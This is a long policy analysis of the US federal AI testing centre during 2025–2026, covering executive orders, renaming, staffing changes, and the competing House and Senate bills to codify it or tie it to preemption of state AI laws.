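While the centre was changing directors, the White House was drafting an executive order to give the government early access to advanced models. Trump pulled an earlier version over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

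The version Trump signed on 2 June, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, settled on 30 days. It gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme that works roughly as follows:

- The government develops a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes the decision.
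- If the model does meet it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for the companies. The order also says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or government clearance before a model's release.

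The order does not mention the centre. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the scheme. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, though according to BGR even this requirement was missing from the May draft. The order does not list NIST among the officials the NSA director must consult on which models are covered.

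This was a setback for the centre's standing, though perhaps less of one in practice. The order's scheme is about cyber abilities, so the centre could still work on biological and chemical risks. The centre also takes part in the administration's testing of models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. But Biden had made the Commerce Department and NIST mainly responsible for developing AI evaluations, and Trump gave the most urgent part of that work to the security agencies. He could do this by executive order because no statute assigned the work to anyone.

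### Autumn 2026

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

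Agencies had to leave the wording of laws unchanged. The State Department, for example, told its staff to change the wording of emails, speeches and official titles but to preserve legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). No statute protected the centre's name in this way.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the decision followed a meeting with AI executives the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The other leaders Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and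 how the government should respond, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force is also to suggest ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", which it can do without a new law.

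The force is a policy group and does not replace the centre's testers. A week later, the news site The Information reported a plan that would affect them more directly. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's summary of the report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

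In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

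### What the centre lost and kept

The table compares the institute Trump inherited with the centre in late 2026.

| Component | January 2025 | Late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, after a year as CAISI | Lost, twice |
| Mission | AI safety, including evaluation of advanced models | National-security testing, standards, foreign models, support for American industry | Narrower on safety, wider on foreign competition |
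| Leadership | Permanent director | NIST's director as acting head since July | Lost |
| Headcount | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure; Associated Press reports departures | Probably smaller |
| Budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | Kept |
| Model access | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Work with those two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Expanded |
| Published evaluations | Yes | Stopped by August 2026, after the DeepSeek report of 2025 | Lost |

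Obernolte's remark in January 2026 that the functions were much the same was fair at the time. The centre had recently published the DeepSeek evaluation, and its budget was intact. Burns's removal, the June order, the halt in publication and the White House's plan to move senior staff all came later.

The centre's growing access to models is the best argument that the administration has not stripped it of its capacity. In mid-2026 its scientists were examining unreleased models from five leading developers, according to Financial Express. Companies do not usually share their most valuable products with an office that can't make use of them. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, Associated Press reported. But a company might cooperate mainly to stay on good terms with Washington, and the number of companies involved is a poor measure of how thoroughly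 the centre tests their models. The administration is also willing to use access as a political tool, and has asked developers to withhold models from British testers.

The halt in publication makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the centre has become better at testing since 2025 or has lost the people who could do it. Part of the halt may have an innocent explanation, because the June order classified the government's cyber benchmarks. But secrecy about cyber tests would not explain why a body whose purpose includes setting standards has stopped publishing its research altogether.

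Critics quoted by Associated Press worry that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Removing a director over his former employer certainly looks political. But the institute was always open to political influence, since both presidents could give it orders through the Commerce Department. NIST, an agency with a reputation for neutrality, used to stand between the testers and the president's advisers, and the new arrangement partly bypasses it.

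Others told the news agency that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use the money, since its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But this kind of influence depends on particular people keeping their jobs. Cairncross, one of the two officials the centre's senior staff were supposed to report to, left in mid-November, about five weeks after the plan became public. According to Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, Clayton is filling in for him until the Senate confirms a successor. Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force.

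## The 2026 Senate and House bills to write the US centre into law

Members of both chambers tried again in 2026 to write the centre into law. Four senators introduced S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, on 26 February. Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously before the end of the month. No Senate committee had yet voted on S. 3952 by early September.

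The senators want a centre that mainly helps companies and agencies develop voluntary standards, much as Michael Kratsios recommended in January. Obernolte wants one that mainly tests advanced models for security risks.

### The Senate bill

Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper had also sponsored the 2024 version. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, lawmakers had hoped to attach it to a must-pass bill, but it was not included in the annual defence bill amid opposition from a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz.

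The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows the text the committee approved in 2024. It would give NIST 90 days to set up the centre, under the name Howard Lutnick gave it in 2025. The centre's mission would again be to help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Of the two additions Cruz won in 2024, the sponsors kept the one on outside fellows and dropped the one on race, sex and AI.

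The centre's list of functions has grown from seven to seventeen, and the centre "shall carry out" all of them. It would have to assess AI systems, using public information or whatever companies volunteer, and examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also have to list occupations that need AI training, study how the government could use AI against fraud, and hold meetings twice a year. The senators didn't rank these tasks or set a minimum amount of testing, so a NIST director who agreed with Kratsios could put most of the staff on standards and still comply with the law.

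More of the testing would happen in a separate testbed programme. NIST and the Energy Department would have a year to set it up with the national laboratories, which have powerful computers and facilities for classified work. The two agencies would have to prioritise finding security vulnerabilities, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and would have to let developers volunteer their models for tests. The agencies could choose whether to use the laboratories' computers for this.

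Under the bill, NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for any computing time or expertise it used, unless the Secretary waived the requirement. The bill would authorize no money for the centre. The confidentiality clause for the testbeds is odd because only NIST and the company could see material that the company considered confidential, even though the Energy Department would run the programme jointly with NIST.

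A similar clause covers the centre itself, as in the 2024 bill. It would keep a company's secrets from White House aides, but it would also make it hard for the centre's evaluators to warn the intelligence agencies about a dangerous model if the evidence came from the model's developer.

The senators kept the 2024 bill's larger quota of specially hired technical experts, which would last until the end of 2035. The quota covers all of NIST, so the centre would have to compete with the agency's other laboratories for places.

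As in 2024, outside fellows would have to certify that they would not do officials' work, and inspectors general would check who was paying them. Congressional committees would receive a copy of each certificate within 30 days. These rules are a reasonable answer to Cruz's complaint that AI companies place their own people in government, but they would make it slower to borrow a university specialist for a few months. They would not affect people NIST hired as employees for the "tours of duty" that Kratsios described.

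Companies that the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean government controls could not use the centre's resources. The definition also covers some companies that one of these governments could control but currently does not. The centre could still test Chinese models whose weights are public, as it did with DeepSeek.

The sponsors also repeated the 2024 mistake of mentioning a director whose post the bill doesn't create, and updated only the centre's name.

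### The House bill

Obernolte's bill was 16 pages long in draft, compared with 65 for the senators' bill. It is almost entirely about the centre, which it would rename the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, would have 60 days to establish it and three months to appoint a director.

The word "safety" does not appear in the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). But several of the duties resemble those of the original safety institute. The director would have to:

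- evaluate advanced models from the United States and from rival countries;
- set up a process for developers to sign voluntary testing agreements, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- test and improve defences against attacks such as jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's restrictions, and the theft or tampering of models;
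- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and publish the results;
- compare the abilities of American AI systems with those of rival countries.

Section 278h-1 leaves work such as evaluating advanced models optional. Obernolte's bill would mainly add a legal duty to evaluate them.

Publishing the results would remain optional. The director "may" make an evaluation public, but must not publish information from a company without its consent. A developer could therefore block at least the parts of an unflattering evaluation that relied on its information. Under this text, the centre could also have lawfully stopped publishing in 2026, except that it would have had to release any standards, guidelines or best practices it had finished.

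The table sets out the main differences.

| | S. 3952 (Senate) | H.R. 9363 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Voluntary standards and best practices | Evaluation of security risks |
| Head | No separate director | A director appointed by the Commerce Secretary through the under secretary |
| Testing the centre must do | Assess AI systems; support red-teaming | Evaluate advanced American and foreign models |
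| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on what members of the centre's consortium contributed | Yearly, on budget, goals, foreign competition, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities |
| Companies' confidential material | Only the company and the centre may see it | No publication without consent; no government may use it to regulate the company |
| Special hiring | NIST's quota rises from 15 to 30 | Up to 15 experts for the centre |
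| Authorized money | None for the centre | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| End date | None for the centre; seven years for the testbeds | Five years after enactment |

Unlike the senators, Obernolte would let the centre share companies' material within the government, which would make it easier for the centre to work with the NSA. Regulators could also see the material, but they could not use it against the company that provided it. That restriction is carried over from the 2024 House bill.

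Neither bill would let the centre force a company to provide a model. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents this as a strength because it preserves NIST's non-regulatory role.

### What the Commerce Secretary could still change

Under either bill, the Secretary could not lawfully abolish the centre or move it out of NIST without going back to Congress, at least until the House version expired. The centre's name would also be harder to change. Trump's order to write "Super Intelligence" did not change the wording of statutes, so either bill would put "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" back into the centre's official name.

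The Secretary would keep a lot of control over the centre's work. Obernolte's bill requires the director to be experienced and qualified, but it does not set a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal or require Senate confirmation. A Secretary could appoint a researcher as director and remove him the following week, as happened to Collin Burns.

The duty to evaluate advanced models is also loosely defined. It applies to "covered frontier systems", a term the centre's director would have 180 days to define by publishing the capabilities a model must have to qualify. A director who wanted to do less testing could set a high threshold, and could change it later. The bill doesn't specify how many models the centre must test, or how thoroughly, so a very small programme might satisfy it, although stopping all evaluations would not.

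Some clauses would make the centre harder to ignore. Trump's June order on advanced models didn't mention it. The clauses would require the White House to include the centre's director in any discussions between agencies on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But Congress would find it hard to enforce a right to attend the president's meetings, and a president who did not trust the director could make the important decisions in other meetings.

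The Secretary could also choose to commission a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. Either change would need a new law. The option of a study suggests that Obernolte sees a small unit inside NIST as a first step.

Neither bill does much to protect the staff from political pressure. The 2024 House bill would have created a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity, but the 2026 draft has no such provision. The draft would let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help with recruitment, which Kratsios called the centre's main difficulty, but it would not make those experts harder to dismiss.

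### Five years of law and six years of money

Obernolte's draft authorizes $20 million for each of six fiscal years, but the section that creates the centre would expire five years after enactment.

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and fiscal year 2032 will end on 30 September 2032. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the section would take effect three months into fiscal year 2027 and expire on 31 December 2031, nine months before the end of fiscal year 2032. It would therefore be in force for only 60 of the 72 months for which the bill authorizes money. If he signed it later in fiscal year 2027, the gap at the beginning would be longer and the gap at the end shorter, but the total would still be twelve months.

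PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* puts the six-year total at $120 million. If that were spread evenly, about $100 million would fall before the law expires. The authorization would expire too, because it is part of the section that expires. Obernolte has not publicly explained the mismatch. His 2024 bill had a six-year end date, so he may have shortened the law's duration without changing the years of funding, but this is a guess.

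The end date probably wouldn't close the centre. Congress has funded it since 2024 without an authorizing law, and could do so again in 2032 if the Commerce Department wanted to keep it. But the director's legal duties and the special protection for companies' information would end. The draft has no clause that would continue this protection for material companies had already handed over. Other exemptions in freedom-of-information law would still cover many trade secrets, but regulators might then be able to use information they had been barred from using. Developers would therefore have reason to hesitate if asked to share sensitive material in the fourth year.

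The $20 million is twice the centre's current appropriation. But it's only a ceiling, and the centre has received far less than Congress authorized for NIST's AI work in section 278h-1.

### The funding dispute in committee

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. On 4 June, two weeks before he introduced H.R. 9363, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger draft bill. It would authorize $100 million a year for the same centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

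When the Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the bill's funding for the centre to $100 million. Roll Call reported that he called the existing amount "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop. Obernolte withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that the figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor.

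Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also wanted more than $20 million. But he said the committee should authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with the sponsors on the right number. He was probably worried that a larger sum would lose the bill Republican votes on the House floor, though he didn't say so. In the reported remarks, no one defended $20 million as the right amount.

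The committee also postponed the question of staff. Obernolte offered an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed, then withdrew it because he did not know what the right number was. The bill therefore kept its cap of 15, which its sponsor thought was too low.

The House Science Committee adopted three Democratic amendments to H.R. 9363 by voice vote, according to its record of the meeting. They added standards for AI agents, research on how to explain what AI systems do, and monitoring of AI that carries out AI research by itself. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina withdrew a proposal for child-safety assessments. The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0.

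### Why Republicans backed codification

Several Republicans had supported codification before the unanimous vote, so it marked less of a change in position than it might seem. Obernolte had sponsored the 2024 House bill with the committee's Republican chair at the time, and the committee had approved it without a recorded vote. Young and Blackburn had also supported codification under Biden. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that a bipartisan House task force co-led by Obernolte recommended codification in the previous Congress.

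The biggest change was that Trump's officials had adopted the institute by 2026, whereas a Republican who voted for it in 2024 was making a Biden creation permanent. Kratsios told the House in January that codifying the centre was an "important part of the larger AI agenda" for the administration. The Senate bill's sponsors used this support to promote it, with Senator Todd Young's office describing the bill in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the centre's "pro-innovation rebranding".

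The House bill was also easier for Republicans to defend as a security measure. Its sponsor had put security in the name, required comparisons with foreign rivals and barred the centre from regulating anyone. By mid-July it had eight sponsors, six of them Republicans. The Hugging Face attack, which Obernolte cited in July, cannot explain the committee vote because it happened afterwards.

Cruz has shown little sign of changing his mind. He now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which normally has to approve S. 3952 before it can go to the floor. The sponsors kept his clause on fellows, perhaps to win him over, and they can tell him that the centre is no longer a Biden administration body. But his argument about regulatory capture applies just as well to the new bill.

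### Supporters and critics

Industry and advocacy groups welcomed the Senate bill, and Senator Todd Young's office published their statements on the day he introduced it. The Software & Information Industry Association complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the American centre's staff and funding. That is a good argument for giving the centre more money, but S. 3952 doesn't authorize any. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's proposed testing infrastructure and asked Congress to follow it with laws on AI's effects on workers and families.

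Most criticism has been that voluntary testing is not enough. When the House committee approved its package of AI bills in June, progressive Democrats and consumer advocates were pressing for binding rules on safety and on labelling AI-generated content, Legis1 reported.

In November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to make developers give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would solve the problem of access, which neither codification bill addresses, but it would make the NSA the main tester.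 The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

Cantwell, who wrote S. 3952 with Young, also seems to think that writing the centre into law is only part of what Congress should do. In October she published her own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, which Law360 covered in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Where the bills stand

In early September, PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed the Senate bill as introduced, more than six months after Young and Cantwell brought it forward.

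H.R. 9363 got further but also stalled. None of the AI bills the Science Committee approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the bills could be combined for a single floor vote in December. In late November he still hoped to get his wider AI package through the House before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*).

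If the bills expire, their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Senate majority at 56 to 44. Cruz would lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, most likely to Cantwell, its senior Democrat.

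## The 2026 proposals that tie the centre to limits on state AI laws

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a larger draft bill, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written the centre into law and put it in charge of new safety rules for the biggest AI developers. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, because federal law would have displaced state law (preemption).

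### The centre in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. The draft doesn't require the centre to stay inside NIST.

The director would have 27 duties. The other 2026 bills include many of the same ones, such as evaluating American and foreign models, supporting red-teaming and listing occupations that need AI training. But the centre would also license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. It would set the auditors' qualifications, read their reports, suspend bad auditors, and refer developers to the Attorney General.

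This would have turned a voluntary testing office into something close to a regulator, but the auditors would have had the strongest rights of access. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would have checked each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. The centre's own assessments of models would still have had to rely on public information or whatever the company volunteered. Over time, the centre could have become good at reading audits without getting better at testing models.

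The centre would also receive reports of safety incidents from companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in annual revenue. The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023. These companies would have 15 days to tell the director about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model. If people were in immediate danger, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

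Like the 2024 House bill, the draft would bar any government from regulating a company on the basis of information that company gave the centre. This makes sense for a voluntary tester, but it fits badly with a draft that also requires the centre to refer cases to the Attorney General. A developer could argue that the clause barred the use of anything it handed over while the centre was reviewing its audit.

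The draft was much more generous than Obernolte's later bill, H.R. 9363, although its $100 million a year would have to pay for overseeing auditors and handling incident reports as well as testing. The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary hire any number of technical experts. In committee, Obernolte tried to restore roughly what he had proposed at the start of June by offering amendments to H.R. 9363, but he withdrew them.

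The centre could also have charged fees to large developers and auditors, up to the cost of its work under the Act, and spent the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. This power might have been worth more than the authorization to an office that has to ask for its $10 million again every year. The fees would also have made the centre financially dependent on the companies it was supposed to examine, the kind of closeness Ted Cruz complained about in 2024.

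The section on the centre would expire three years after enactment, along with the power to charge fees.

### What the states would have given up

For three years, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate what happens once a model is in use. Saxena reported that Trahan's office named two California laws the draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other covers watermarks on AI-generated content. The draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

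Putting the centre in the same bill as rules like these makes practical sense. If Congress takes over frontier safety from the states, someone in the federal government has to judge whether an auditor's methods are sound and whether an incident report is alarming. The centre already employs people who evaluate models. A second team would take years to build and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

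The political reason for combining the two was that each party would get something. Republicans who disliked state regulation would get preemption, which Trump had struggled to achieve alone. In December 2025 he had ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, but the effort stalled in the courts, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats would get binding federal rules on the largest developers, with a properly funded centre to oversee them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said the country should not fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also backed the draft.

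Unions and advocacy groups objected to limiting state laws in exchange for federal regulation. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but that restricting states was "not acceptable", MeriTalk reported. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a generational mistake", arguing that for two decades states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

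Carson was opposed even though his group had helped organise the campaign for the 2024 bills. Ted Lieu, who had sponsored the 2024 House bill with Obernolte, did not support the draft either. Hendrix reported that Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu does support codifying the centre, and has his own bill that would do so.

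Critics could also have raised the Act's funding. States would have lost their powers under the Act without any further action, but the $100 million was only an authorization, and Congress could have kept appropriating $10 million. Fees would have covered some of the difference, but only after the director had written rules for collecting them. States might therefore have given up their laws for a federal overseer that was not ready to do the work. The three-year limit reduced this risk, though AI can change a lot in three years.

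### The FRONTIER Act leaves the centre out

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The centre went into H.R. 9363, which the Science Committee approved that summer. The safety rules and preemption went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Energy and Commerce is the main committee for that bill.

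The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention the centre. The Commerce Secretary would instead appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to do the jobs that the June draft gave to the centre's director.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the centre | Established in law | Not mentioned |
| Who licenses auditors and receives incident reports | The centre's director | A new Under Secretary for AI Security |
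| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Authorized money | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Fees | From large developers and auditors, to cover the centre's costs under the Act | From large developers, to cover the cost of registering them |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports |
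| End date | Three years | None |

The preemption clause is now narrower but no longer has an end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the clause targets the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the new clause covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

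The new under secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and could order extra audits and demand unredacted audit reports and the evidence behind them. But the bill doesn't give the office any testers or authorize money to hire them.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Before making the formal finding behind a final order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published methods for one. A department that never published any could therefore skip the assessment. The centre is the obvious place to develop and apply such methods, but the bill does not require the Secretary to ask it to do either.

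Keeping the centre out of the FRONTIER Act may still have been sensible. Developers give the centre access voluntarily, and they might be less willing if the same office could refer them for prosecution. Keeping it out also protects NIST's reputation as a neutral body. However, H.R. 9363 limits how regulators may use companies' information. If Congress passed both bills as written, the centre might discover a dangerous flaw in a model during voluntary tests, but the new under secretary, in the same department, could be barred from acting on what the company had disclosed and have to send in an auditor to find the flaw again.

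### Did the package help the centre?

So far there is little sign that it did. The centre made progress only after Obernolte separated it from preemption. The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 with no votes against it. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November. Preemption had not attracted new sponsors either. Three Republicans and three Democrats had backed the June draft, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six as the bill's sponsors.

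But the separation left the version of the centre that passed committee with a fifth of the money and a cap of 15 on special hires. A centre with new legal duties towards auditors and developers would have had a much stronger case for $100 million than one that did voluntary testing. The large budget may only ever have been plausible as part of a bargain.

The package may also have slowed H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. If House leaders were waiting for the combined December vote that Obernolte had suggested, then opposition to another bill delayed H.R. 9363, which almost nobody opposed. This is a guess, since the leaders have not explained why they didn't schedule it. Preemption also doesn't explain every failure or delay. The 2024 bills had no preemption clause and died anyway, and Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Senate bill, S. 3952, has made less progress than Obernolte's even though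 it isn't part of his package.

The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed, and quoted the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who considered it a "positive step". The columnist doubted that Congress would pass the act without weakening it. Even if it passed, the centre would still have no statutory basis, because that provision is in the other bill.

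### Lieu's bill and the National Security Agency bill

Lieu's alternative is H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act*. It is also a broad bill, but the centre comes first, in a title on standards, testing and evaluations. The director of NIST would establish the centre, which would keep it closer to the agency than Obernolte and Trahan's draft would. The duty would apply only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The 2024 House bill that Lieu sponsored had the same condition.

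The American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency, rather than the centre, carry out compulsory reviews. The agency has secure facilities, a large budget and a firm place in government, so it needs much less help from Congress than the centre does. But it does much of its work in secret, and it isn't a standards body. If it became the compulsory reviewer, developers would have less reason to give the centre the same model voluntarily, and experts who wanted to test unreleased models for the government could work somewhere better funded than the centre.

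Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act place the power to compel companies outside the centre. The bills that would only codify the centre keep companies' cooperation with it voluntary. Only the June draft would have given the centre both a legal basis and a regulatory role, and its sponsors abandoned that combination within seven weeks.

### Congress in early December 2026

The November elections weakened Obernolte's bargaining position. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to Lau and colleagues, and will control both chambers from January. That will put Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

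Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal rules, so states could keep stricter ones. This would address much of what Shuler and Carson objected to. She would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the centre.

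Trahan's version gives Republicans much less reason to vote for it. A company operating in several states would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so it would not get the single national standard that Houchin wanted. Trahan will probably need some Republican votes even in the new Congress, because Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. She may have to trade preemption for votes again in 2027, though on better terms.

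After Thanksgiving, the House and Senate had about three weeks of work left in the present Congress and still had to finish the annual defence bill and government funding, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026). Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, told CPR News it was "hard to imagine" getting anything done before the end of the year. On 1 December the House passed a large bill to speed up permits for energy projects, with 46 Democrats in favour, so Congress could still pass major legislation when enough members of both parties wanted it.

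The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the centre's most realistic route into law before January. H.R. 9363 is short, cheap and uncontroversial, which is what negotiators look for in an addition. But the main fight over AI in that bill has been about exports of advanced chips to China, after a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues list four chip proposals that members wanted to attach, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. In early December, it was unclear whether the final text would include anything about the centre. Cruz's opposition helped keep similar text out of an earlier defence bill, and he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the new Congress begins.

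Even if a last-minute success gave the centre a statute by Christmas, its funding might not increase before late March. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that government funding runs out on 11 December and that negotiators were discussing a stopgap of about three months. Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's spending, which for the centre means a rate of $10 million a year.

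If Congress passes none of the bills by 3 January 2027, they all expire, including H.R. 9363, S. 3952, the FRONTIER Act, Lieu's bill and the American AI Security Act. The state laws targeted by the FRONTIER Act would stay in force. The centre would also stay open, with its name and instructions set by the administration.

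## Britain's promised AI bill, 2024 to mid-2026

From July 2024 British ministers promised to legislate on advanced AI, and from November they said the law would also change the UK institute's legal position. By June 2026 they had not introduced a bill, published a draft or opened the public consultation that was supposed to come first. The government could probably have passed a bill, unlike Congress, which could not pass the ones it had. The ministers' plans are known only from speeches, official replies and remarks to journalists, which do not all describe the same law.

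### From test results to models

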